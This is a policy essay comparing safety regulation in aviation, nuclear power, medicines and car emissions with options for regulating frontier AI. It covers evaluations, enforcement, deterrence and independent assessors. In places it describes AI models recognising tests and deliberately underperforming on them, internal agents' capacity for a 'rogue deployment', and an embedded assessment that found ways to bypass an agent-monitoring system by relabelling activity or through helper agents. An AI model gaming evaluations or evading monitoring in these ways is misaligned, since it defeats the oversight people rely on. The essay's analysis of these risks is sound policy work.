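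The checks on BAE Systems failed too. The ministry's project team did not examine the work properly, and QinetiQ, the company meant to give independent advice, approved it without reading the reports carefully enough. Each organisation could cite the others' involvement as a reason for confidence. Haddon-Cave also criticised how such documents were produced in general. Many were long, written by outside consultants and of little use to the people who flew and maintained the aircraft.

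He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, concentrating them on the main risks, and having the people who operate the equipment help write them. He also recommended an independent regulator for military aviation, which the ministry set up in 2010. An old aircraft with a long service record is very different from a new AI model, but a developer that has released several models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption about the next one.

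### What happened to accident rates

Flying has become much safer under the one-in-a-billion rule. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. But no one can say how much of the improvement came from the required risk assessments. Over the same period, airlines adopted better engines, flight simulators and warning systems that help pilots avoid mountains and other aircraft. Investigators also publish the causes of crashes so that the whole industry can correct them.

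The nuclear record is too short to confirm the estimates. About 100 American reactors operated over the four decades to 2016, or roughly 4,000 reactor-years, and only one accident, Three Mile Island, damaged a core. At the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number would be 0.4, so one accident is unsurprising. But the same record is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 160,000 reactor-years.

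Since the safety case rules came into force in 1993, no accident on a British offshore platform has been nearly as severe as Piper Alpha. This is weak evidence that the rules reduced the risk, because Britain had only one such disaster in the 21 years between its first offshore gas production and 1988. If the risk had stayed at one disaster every 21 years, there would still have been about a 21% chance of none in the 33 years after the rules took effect.

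Smaller accidents provide more data. The number of serious oil and gas leaks on British platforms more than halved between about 2000 and the mid-2010s. But production fell by about two thirds over roughly the same period, and the industry ran its own campaign against leaks. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The argument for safety cases rests mainly on the weaknesses that inquiries found in the older rules.

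### What AI lacks and what it could adopt

AI developers cannot simply copy these calculations. Engineers know roughly how often a valve or a sensor fails because thousands of similar ones have been used for years. The failure rate of an AI safeguard depends partly on attackers who learn from their mistakes. Even the NRC's advisers considered sabotage one reason nobody could confidently show that core melts were much rarer than 1 in 10,000 a year.

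Designs also change much faster in AI. An airliner design stays in production for decades, and its manufacturer needs approval for significant changes. A frontier developer may replace its best model within months, before anyone has collected much data on how it fails. Trained pilots fly an airliner within fixed limits of speed and altitude, while a general-purpose model has millions of untrained users who can ask it for almost anything. A bank or hospital that uses AI for one task could set narrower limits, so the older methods would suit that use better.

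A government could still require approval before release. The first nuclear regulators could not calculate accident probabilities, so for about two decades they licensed reactors on the basis of pessimistic assumptions and physical barriers. An AI regulator could likewise assume that a model has a dangerous ability unless there is good evidence against it, and require restricted access or strong safeguards. This would sometimes delay a harmless model, and current safeguards contain a model's abilities less reliably than concrete walls contain radiation.

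The state could also set the risk threshold itself. The NRC took seven years to agree on its safety goals, but its advisers produced a trial version within 18 months of recommending them. A government could likewise publish provisional limits for AI in about 18 months and use them to check whether developers' capability thresholds are strict enough. It could do this even if it did not trust risk estimates enough to base individual approvals on them.

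The law could require AI developers to argue that their systems are safe, as it requires operators of British offshore platforms to do. The Nimrod case suggests that the staff who run the system should help write the argument, and that reviewers should look at the unresolved hazards before they read the conclusion. A regulator with the power to refuse release would also need its own specialists who can recalculate the developer's most important estimates. The FAA did not ground the 737 MAX after the first crash, although it had the power to do so and its own estimate gave it a reason.

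## Approval by test in medicines and cars

Medicines and cars are the closest precedents for letting AI evaluations decide whether a developer may release a model, because in both industries a product that fails its test stays off the market. Engineers can calculate much of an airliner's safety from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody can calculate from a molecule's structure whether it will keep heart patients alive, so regulators make drug companies test new medicines on people. Car regulators measure exhaust emissions.

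### What a drug has to prove

Since 1938, American companies have had to show that a drug is safe before selling it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013). But under the 1938 law, a company could start selling after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not objected. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, then caused thousands of severe birth defects. In response, Congress passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which prohibited the sale of any new drug without approval and made companies prove that their drugs work.

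Under the 1962 law, the FDA must refuse a drug if tests show it is unsafe, if there is no "substantial evidence" that it works, or if there is too little information to tell whether it is safe. Poor testing therefore counts against the company, which is not the case under most AI developers' thresholds.

Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. Companies usually collect it in phases, after laboratory and animal tests:

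| Phase | Typical number of people | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Find a tolerable dose and the most obvious side effects |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Look for signs that the drug works in patients |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Measure the benefit and collect data on side effects |
| 4 | Several thousand, after approval | Look for rare or delayed harms |

In a phase 3 trial, researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug or to a control group, which gets a placebo or an existing treatment. Without a control group, they could not tell the drug's effect from natural recovery. They also choose the primary endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the trial has succeeded, before they see any results. If a company could instead pick its endpoint afterwards from 20 independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of looking good by luck, it could claim success in about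 40% of its trials of a useless drug (1 − 0.975^20).

In 1981 the FDA approved timolol for survivors of heart attacks after a Norwegian trial with 1,884 patients. Over an average of 17 months, 98 of the 945 patients on timolol died (10.4%), compared with 152 of the 939 on placebo (16.2%). If timolol did nothing, a difference this large in its favour would occur in about one trial in 10,000.

### How strict the test should be

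Most trials give less decisive results, so a regulator has to choose how often it is willing to approve a useless drug. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) puts the chance that such a drug succeeds in a single trial at 250 in 10,000. If it has to succeed in two, the chance falls to about 6 in 10,000 (0.025²). The FDA traditionally relied on two trials, although it has had the power to accept one since 1997. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary, then senior FDA officials, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default.

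The effect depends on how many of the drugs in testing really work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and a drug that works has a 90% chance of succeeding in each trial:

| Drugs that work | Trials required | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 | 2 | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 1 | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
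| 500 | 2 | 405 | 0.3 | 0.08% |

Prasad and Makary argue in effect that drug development has moved towards the lower half of this table, because scientists now understand much better how a drug should work before they test it. A second trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years. They also note that two trials with a poor control group or a dubious endpoint can be less informative than one good trial. This is true, but it is a reason to demand better trials and does not by itself justify requiring fewer. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

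### How trials miss harms

A trial large enough to show that a drug works is often too small to reveal a rare side effect. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case. If a million people later take the drug, it would seriously harm about 100 of them.

More common harms can also get through testing. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A later trial with 8,076 arthritis patients tested whether those on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach and gut problems than those on an older drug, naproxen. They had about half as many. But 0.4% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial could not settle the question because nobody in it took a placebo.

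Vioxx stayed on sale until September 2004, by which time more than 80 million people had taken it. Merck had designed a placebo-controlled trial to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. By that September, the trial had recorded heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx and 26 of 1,299 on placebo.

A trial can also measure the wrong thing. In the 1980s the FDA approved encainide and flecainide, which suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign, so many doctors assumed the drugs would save lives. When researchers later counted deaths in a randomised trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

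Substitute endpoints sometimes work well. Prasad and Makary cite the leukaemia drug imatinib, which the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts, and deaths later fell sharply. AI evaluators rely on substitutes more heavily, but have rarely been able to check them against the outcomes they are meant to predict.

### The cost of saying no

Critics of the FDA argue that strict approval kills people by keeping good drugs from them. In the timolol trial, the drug prevented about 58 deaths per 1,000 patients. If 100,000 suitable patients a year went without it, each year of delay would lead to about 5,800 more deaths. A British-led trial had already suggested in 1975 that a similar drug, practolol, saved heart patients.

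But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker soon withdrew the tablets. The FDA had never approved it, so the agency's caution protected Americans from practolol while delaying the benefits of safer drugs of the same type. The simple calculation also overstates the harm from the delay, because American doctors could already prescribe propranolol, a related drug that the FDA had approved for other heart conditions.

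The right degree of caution depends on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat estimated in 2019 that a regulator trying to minimise total harm should accept a 24–28% chance of approving a useless drug for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly. For prostate cancer they recommended 1.2–1.5%, stricter than the usual 2.5%. Such estimates depend on how one values the harms, but they are a good reason not to use one threshold for every disease.

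The FDA approves a drug by weighing its measured benefit against its risks, not by test score alone, so it accepts side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, under strict controls to prevent pregnant women from taking it. The drug was still as dangerous to a foetus as ever, but the benefit to these patients was large and the controls reduced the risk. To make the same kind of judgement, an AI regulator would need evidence of a model's benefits, which tests for dangerous abilities do not provide.

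### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

Car regulators use a more mechanical test. The car runs in place on rollers while a driver follows a set speed profile and instruments measure the exhaust. The standard American profile imitates 11 miles of city driving in about 31 minutes. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that the test conditions are public and standardised so that an independent party can run the test fairly. But knowing the conditions also lets a manufacturer program a car to behave differently during the test.

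Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in several steps:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure. If they were within a range that included test conditions, it assumed that a test was under way and kept the emission controls working properly.
2. It then compared the distance the car had covered with the time that had passed. Each official test produces a known curve of distance against time, and the software stored upper and lower limits around these curves.
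3. Once the car had strayed outside all the stored limits, the software switched to its ordinary driving mode, in which the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides.

Later versions stored ten sets of limits. For three of them, the software also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees, since a car on rollers does not need steering. The software did not have to recognise tests accurately, because if it treated a real journey as a test, the car only ran more cleanly than necessary. Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of engine software and found a potential "defeat device", the legal term for such a mechanism, in 406 of them.

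### What the road tests found

The cheating was discovered because researchers measured cars' emissions on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them around California. California's air regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The American limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

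| Car | Laboratory result (grams per kilometre) | Road result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly route |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, and their measurements did not prove that anyone had cheated. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, and admitted cheating only when American regulators would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

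According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with defeat devices in the United States, starting with the 2009 model year, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

The European Union was already developing a road test before the scandal. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass both a road test and an improved laboratory test, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023). Traffic and routes vary, so software cannot recognise the road test by matching the journey to a stored curve. The rules allow higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory because portable instruments are less precise. At first a diesel car could emit 2.1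 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, or 168 milligrams. The factor later fell to 1.43 and then to 1.1, which allows 88 milligrams.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, has tested 117 cars on the road since 2015. Most older diesels exceeded their laboratory limits, some by a wide margin, emitting up to several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met their limits. This is good evidence that the road test worked, but only within the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that the rules cover. A test also controls only the pollution it measures. The EU's first limits on particles from brakes and tyres took effect on 29 November 2026, and applied at first only to newly approved models (The Portugal Brief, *From 29 November, Europe Starts Counting the Particles*, 2026).

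### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Like Volkswagen's cars, frontier AI models often recognise tests, but someone designed the cars to cheat. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that the supplier Bosch wrote the code and that Volkswagen enabled it. Investigators could therefore find the mechanism in the software, and prosecutors could hold people responsible.

A model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. There may be no single piece of code to find, and a ban on defeat devices would not apply to a developer who had not designed one. Large fines would also deter less, since the developer might not know about the problem. A better rule for AI would follow the European road test and hold the company responsible for the gap between test results and actual use, whatever caused it.

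Volkswagen's software was also much easier to fool than a language model, which can use any clue in the material it reads to recognize a test. The software checked only a handful of measurements, so driving an unfamiliar route was enough to fool it. A road test also measures the pollution itself, while most AI evaluations measure only a proxy for harm.

### What makes a test strong enough

The three kinds of test compare as follows:

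| Feature | New medicines | Car emissions | AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol | The company writes it before the trial, and the FDA can review it | The law prescribes it | Evaluators mostly design their own and often change them between models |
| Agreed endpoint | A health outcome chosen in advance | Grams of pollutant per kilometre | A score, often without an agreed pass mark |
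| Representative conditions | Real patients, though often healthier than later users | Rollers and, in the EU, real roads | Mostly proxy tasks, which models may recognise |
| Consequence of failure | No approval | No approval | Usually extra safeguards under the developer's own policy |
| Surveillance after sale | Companies must report harms, and the FDA can withdraw approval | Authorities test cars in use and can order recalls | Developers monitor use, but reporting systems are new |

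An AI regulator could quickly copy some of this by making developers state the endpoint, the pass mark and the analysis before they test a model, as the AI Security Institute already tries to do for its own tests. It should be more careful about publishing the tasks. Publishing a trial protocol doesn't change how well a drug works, but developers can train a model on published questions, just as Volkswagen could program a car for a published speed profile.

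Testing under representative conditions is the hardest feature to copy for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) notes that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, so policymakers cannot rely on one method as medicine often relies on randomised trials. A model's abilities can also grow when someone connects it to new tools, whereas an approved pill stays chemically the same.

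Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harms after release. The 1962 law created one for drugs by requiring companies to keep records and report what they learned. It also allowed the government to suspend an approval immediately if a drug was an imminent hazard. Even so, Vioxx was on sale for five years, and Volkswagen sold diesels rigged to pass emissions tests for about six. An AI regulator would need to detect problems much faster, because a frontier model would be obsolete within five or six years.

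## What makes a requirement enforceable

The FDA can keep a failed drug off the market because American law specifies in advance what the company has to prove, who decides whether it has, and what happens if it hasn't. A law on AI needs to specify the same things, whether it relies on model evaluations or risk assessments.

### The parts of an enforceable rule

A developer can satisfy a general duty to assess risks with very little work, so a regulator could hardly prove a breach. An enforceable law has to settle six things:

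| What the law has to settle | With model evaluations | With risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
| A duty precise enough to breach | The law can prescribe tasks, numbers of attempts and what to report | The law can prescribe which scenarios to cover, but hardly how good the reasoning must be |
| A threshold the company does not set | A score, which someone has to link to a level of harm | A level of harm |
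| A named decision-maker | Mainly for borderline or suspicious results | For every case, because estimates involve judgement |
| Access to the model and records | The model with its safeguards off, and transcripts of the tests | Also staff, usage records, monitoring systems and incident reports |
| A consequence | Can follow automatically from the score | Follows from a reasoned decision, which the developer may dispute |
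| A duty to reassess | Evaluators can repeat automated tests within days | Slower, but also covers changes in users and safeguards |

Evaluations are easier to enforce on most of these points, because a regulator can check whether a developer ran a required test and what the model scored. Ease of enforcement helps little if the rule covers the wrong thing. New York City made audits of AI hiring tools mandatory in 2021, but the Center for Democracy and Technology reports that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

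Legislators can set a threshold more easily for risk assessments than for model evaluations. They can debate whether to tolerate $10 million of added damage a year, but few could say whether a score of 60% on a hacking benchmark is too high. They would have to ask specialists, many of whom work for developers.

The duty to reassess needs a list of events that trigger it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests large gains in ability, access to new tools, changes to monitoring, serious incidents and evidence that a safeguard has failed. Outsiders cannot see most of these events, so the law would also have to make developers report them. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* (Schwab) calls for another trigger before training, when a developer plans to use more than a set amount of computing power. An assessor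 could then check whether the developer's safety plan suits the model it is about to build.

### Three styles of regulation

Prescriptive regulation fixes what a company must do. Performance-based regulation fixes a result and lets the company choose how to reach it. Under management-based regulation, the company designs its own controls, and inspectors check the design and whether the company follows it. Evaluations and risk assessments can each take any of these forms:

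| Style | Older example | With evaluations | With risk assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Engineers must trace critical aircraft software to written requirements | Run these tests, with this many attempts | Analyse these scenarios with this method |
| Performance-based | A car may emit only so much nitrogen oxide per kilometre | Score below this limit | Add less than $10 million of damage a year |
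| Management-based | An oil platform needs a safety case | Choose suitable tests and act on the results | Identify your risks and justify your safeguards |

Evaluations resemble performance-based rules because they produce a number, but that number usually measures a proxy, so a developer can meet the limit without achieving the result the legislature wanted. A limit on damage is closer to that result, but nobody can measure the damage before release, so the regulator ends up checking the developer's reasoning, much as it would under a management-based rule.

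Prescriptive rules are the easiest to enforce but go out of date the fastest, since models may saturate a benchmark before a legislature can replace it. Management-based rules adapt better and draw on the developer's greater knowledge of its own system. But they need inspectors who can recognise a bad analysis, and they give developers an incentive to promise as little as possible.

Schwab makes this last objection to laws that let developers write their own safety frameworks and then penalise those who break them. A developer that promises monthly outside tests breaks its framework if it misses a month, while one that promises them "as appropriate" can hardly break it. Charnock and colleagues quote that phrase from the policies of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI promises outside evaluation "when available and feasible" in its policy.

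Schwab therefore wants outside assessors to check compliance, repeat the developer's tests, attack its safeguards and judge whether its framework is adequate. Judging adequacy matters most, because only this check would catch a developer that keeps all its promises but whose promises are weak. It is also the hardest to enforce, since no authoritative standard exists.

### Why a fine may not deter

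Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could gain €500 million by skipping a required assessment and releasing a model three months early. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. If the regulator always caught such breaches, the developer would lose €100 million by breaking the law. But if it catches only one in five, the expected fine is:

20% × €600 million = €120 million

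On average the developer is €380 million better off breaking the law. Removing the incentive would require catching more than 83% of breaches or raising the fine above €2.5 billion (12.5% of turnover). Confiscating the gain on top of the existing fine would raise the expected penalty to only €220 million (20% × €1.1 billion). The calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the resignations that a scandal might cause, so real developers have somewhat more to lose.

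The choice between risk assessments and model evaluations affects the chance of getting caught. If outside assessors routinely repeated the developer's tests and caught 90% of false scores, the expected fine would be €540 million and cheating would no longer be profitable. A risk estimate that is too low is much harder to punish, because the developer can say it made an honest judgement. Penalties for bad risk assessments therefore work best when they apply to facts, such as a concealed incident, an altered record or the omission of a scenario the law required.

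A power to refuse release changes the incentives because the developer may not start selling until the authority agrees. Everyone can see an unapproved release, so the chance of detection is close to 100%. If the authority ordered the model off the market after a week, the developer would have gained about €38 million (a thirteenth of €500 million) and would face a €600 million fine. The developer also has a reason to supply evidence quickly, because it loses money until the model is approved, whereas it keeps earning while a regulator investigates a possible fine.

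Even if a regulator has the power to refuse approval, a developer might obtain approval with false data, and the regulator would again have to detect the deception. A check on release also does not cover a developer's internal use of a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided information, concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. To control such risks, an authority would need powers over training and internal use as well as release.

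### Promises that a company can withdraw

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures did not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It needed nobody's permission because Anthropic itself decided whether the promise still applied.

A company can defend weakening its promise to pause development. If it pauses alone, less careful competitors may overtake it, and the public may be no safer. This is a serious argument against relying on one company to pause, but also for a rule that binds every company. A promise to pause is hardest to keep when a dangerous model is nearly ready and competitors are close behind, which is also when the public most needs the company to keep it.

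It has also been hard to hold companies to later promises. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Each gets the access that OpenAI considers necessary for its assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil a separate commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Mowshowitz considers this claim plausible. Without a law that defines the required access, nobody can settle which promise counts.

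Voluntary arrangements are still useful as trials. They have shown that outsiders can work inside an AI company without causing obvious serious harm, and lawmakers can copy the terms that worked.

### Who checks the developer

A legislature can leave the checking to the developer, to an assessor the developer pays, to a government body or to outsiders who work inside the company.

| Who checks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
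|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the system best and has full access | Profits from a favourable result |
| A paid assessor | Brings specialists and some distance | Wants the developer's business again |
| A government body | Can use legal powers | Often has too few specialists |
| Embedded outsiders | Can see internal systems and talk to staff | Depend on the company's permission unless the law guarantees access |

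The European think tank interface compares internal testing to model providers writing their own exams and grading them. Hiring an outside assessor helps only if the assessor is independent enough to report bad results. Schwab cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron, which it audited while also earning consulting fees, as the kind of conflict that rules on auditors exist to prevent. Many AI assessors are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that they can easily become dependent on the companies they assess.

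Assessors differ in the support they accept from AI companies and their employees. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows such donations and discloses them. In 2025 they made up 38% of its revenue (32% from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees). Transluce had not done any paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. Disclosure helps readers judge possible bias, but an assessor could still lose the money if donors are unhappy with a report.

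Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. One solution would be for a regulator to collect a fee from every developer and pay the assessors itself, so that an assessor would not lose its next contract for writing a harsh report.

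The choice of assessor matters as much as the payment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents developers, describes a system in which developers decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply. Schwab would instead have an independent body accredit assessors for competence and independence, and let developers choose their own assessors for perhaps 18 months while the body gets started. Accreditation would also help with quality. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the existing market for checking AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

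Strict independence is hard to combine with expertise because so few people have the necessary skills. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Charnock and colleagues argue, in effect, that excluding everyone with a past connection to a developer would leave too few assessors. They prefer disclosure, rotation of staff and a waiting period before an assessor may take a job with the company.

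The warnings from the Center for Democracy and Technology imply that assessors, whoever they are, have to cover the main causes of harm and the harms that affect people most, and protect the public more than the company. For example, a superficial certificate that shielded a developer from lawsuits would protect the company more than the public.

### Outside staff inside the company

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, meaning that outsiders get access similar to that of staff.

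The assessment found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting could give an agent's activity a different label, which would bypass the monitoring entirely. Because of another bug, the monitoring missed helper agents started by other agents. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours. METR described some of the weaknesses as "highly non-obvious" without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A test of the model through the public interface could not have found them.

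This exercise is good evidence that access matters, but it was small and Anthropic had invited it. METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix a problem. In the later investigation of OpenAI's July incident, the outsiders could not query the model involved, though OpenAI did let them extend their visit from two days to six.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, because a company's internal systems change too quickly for a yearly visit. Assessors would get the same access as the company's own risk staff, and the company would have to explain any refusal. They would report serious problems to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board and, if both failed to act, to a government body. Similarly, the American nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant, and meat companies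 may not slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present.

Those inspectors, however, work for the state, and the company cannot remove them. Gyges's strongest objection to METR's role is that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that such assessments may achieve little if companies limit access and resources or give the findings little weight in their decisions. A law could fix this without replacing the assessors by guaranteeing their access and requiring the developer to respond to their findings.

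### Who may publish the findings

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six began working inside Anthropic on company equipment, and that Anthropic kept the right to have certain sensitive findings removed.

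METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the following month, showed how much this right can matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason and possibly a good one for safety too. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so readers know how incomplete the public case is, but they have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

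Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts publication differently. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against rumours, but also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that only its staff can provide.

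Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, with a narrow right to remove sensitive information. Schwab argues that no confidentiality agreement should keep findings from the authorities. The public could therefore read an edited version while the regulator with the power to refuse a model's release reads the full report.

### Certifying a failure rate

Some engineers want to replace much of this judgement with a statistical certificate. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system has to meet it. A tester then calculates an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the limit, and the developer has to repeat the process after any material update.

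Their example is a car's automatic braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. The tester takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with glare or a scratched lens. For each copy, the tester records how confident the system is in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the test. The tester repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

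The proposal has three features that most AI rules lack. The authority must state publicly how much failure it accepts, the duty has a clear pass mark, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the test without seeing the model's internal workings.

The difficulty is the size of the numbers. Levy and Perl borrow the limit of one failure in a billion hours from aviation and use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to find the necessary sample. For a margin of error t and 99% confidence, the number of images is:

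n = ln(100) ÷ 2t²

If the limit is 1% and the measured rate is 0.5%, the margin can be 0.5 percentage points, which requires about 92,000 images. A margin of one in a billion would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or about 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second. The case study is a proof of concept and does not certify a real braking system.

The assumption that scores follow a bell curve is another weak point. When researchers added typing errors to the text given to language models, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer held. The estimates could still be close. In one check, the method estimated that 94.44% of results were correct, and the true figure was 94.61%. That error is small compared with a failure rate of about 5%, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the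 conditions until the scores fit the curve, which would leave the excluded conditions uncertified.

The certificate also covers only random disturbances, not deliberate attacks. It could suit a system with a narrow task where a failure rate of around 1% is tolerable, such as sorting documents. A regulator could not use it to determine how often criminals will get past a frontier model's safeguards.

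### How much testing a regulator may demand

A regulator that wants more certainty can always ask for another test, so the law also needs to limit what the regulator can demand. In the EU, measures have to be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* applies these conditions to model evaluations. A test is suitable if it is realistic, rigorous, specific to the risk and sensitive enough to detect changes in ability. It is necessary if no other test gives at least as much information with less burden. If a €50,000 test were as informative as a €500,000 test, the regulator could demand only the cheaper one. A test is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh what it reveals.

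The paper recommends starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. To test a model's hacking ability, a regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval, which directs the model to the part of the code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to find flaws on its own. If the model succeeds, the regulator could require BountyBench, which is more realistic, or CyberGym, which is larger and apparently the most expensive of the three.

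Suppose a regulator has to check ten models, and a simple test costs €20,000 per model and a full one €500,000. Giving all ten the full test would cost €5 million. If eight clearly fail the simple test and only the other two take the full one, the total falls to €1.2 million. But a model that deliberately did badly on the simple test, or that the evaluators prompted badly, would escape the full one. The regulator could reduce this risk by giving the full test to one of the eight at random, for another €500,000.

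Burden includes both financial cost and interference with the developer's business, and it depends on the developer's size. A €2 million assessment is 0.01% of a €20 billion turnover but 10% of a €20 million one. Under the paper's approach, regulators can also consider whether a developer caused its own difficulties. A company that left only three days for testing before a launch would have weak grounds to complain about the rush. There is no method yet for weighing information against burden, so regulators will have to use judgement, and EU courts give them some discretion in complex technical cases.

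### Delay and capture

For a large developer, waiting can cost far more than testing. In the deterrence example, releasing a model three months early was worth €500 million, so a two-week review would cost the developer about €77 million. Users would also wait longer for a model that might help them. Charnock and colleagues point out that assessors can do some of the work during training, leaving less to check at the end.

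A legal deadline would limit the delay further, but the law has to specify what happens if the authority misses it. If silence counted as approval, as it did under the American drug law of 1938, an understaffed authority would approve dangerous models by doing nothing. If silence counted as refusal, the authority could block harmless models the same way.

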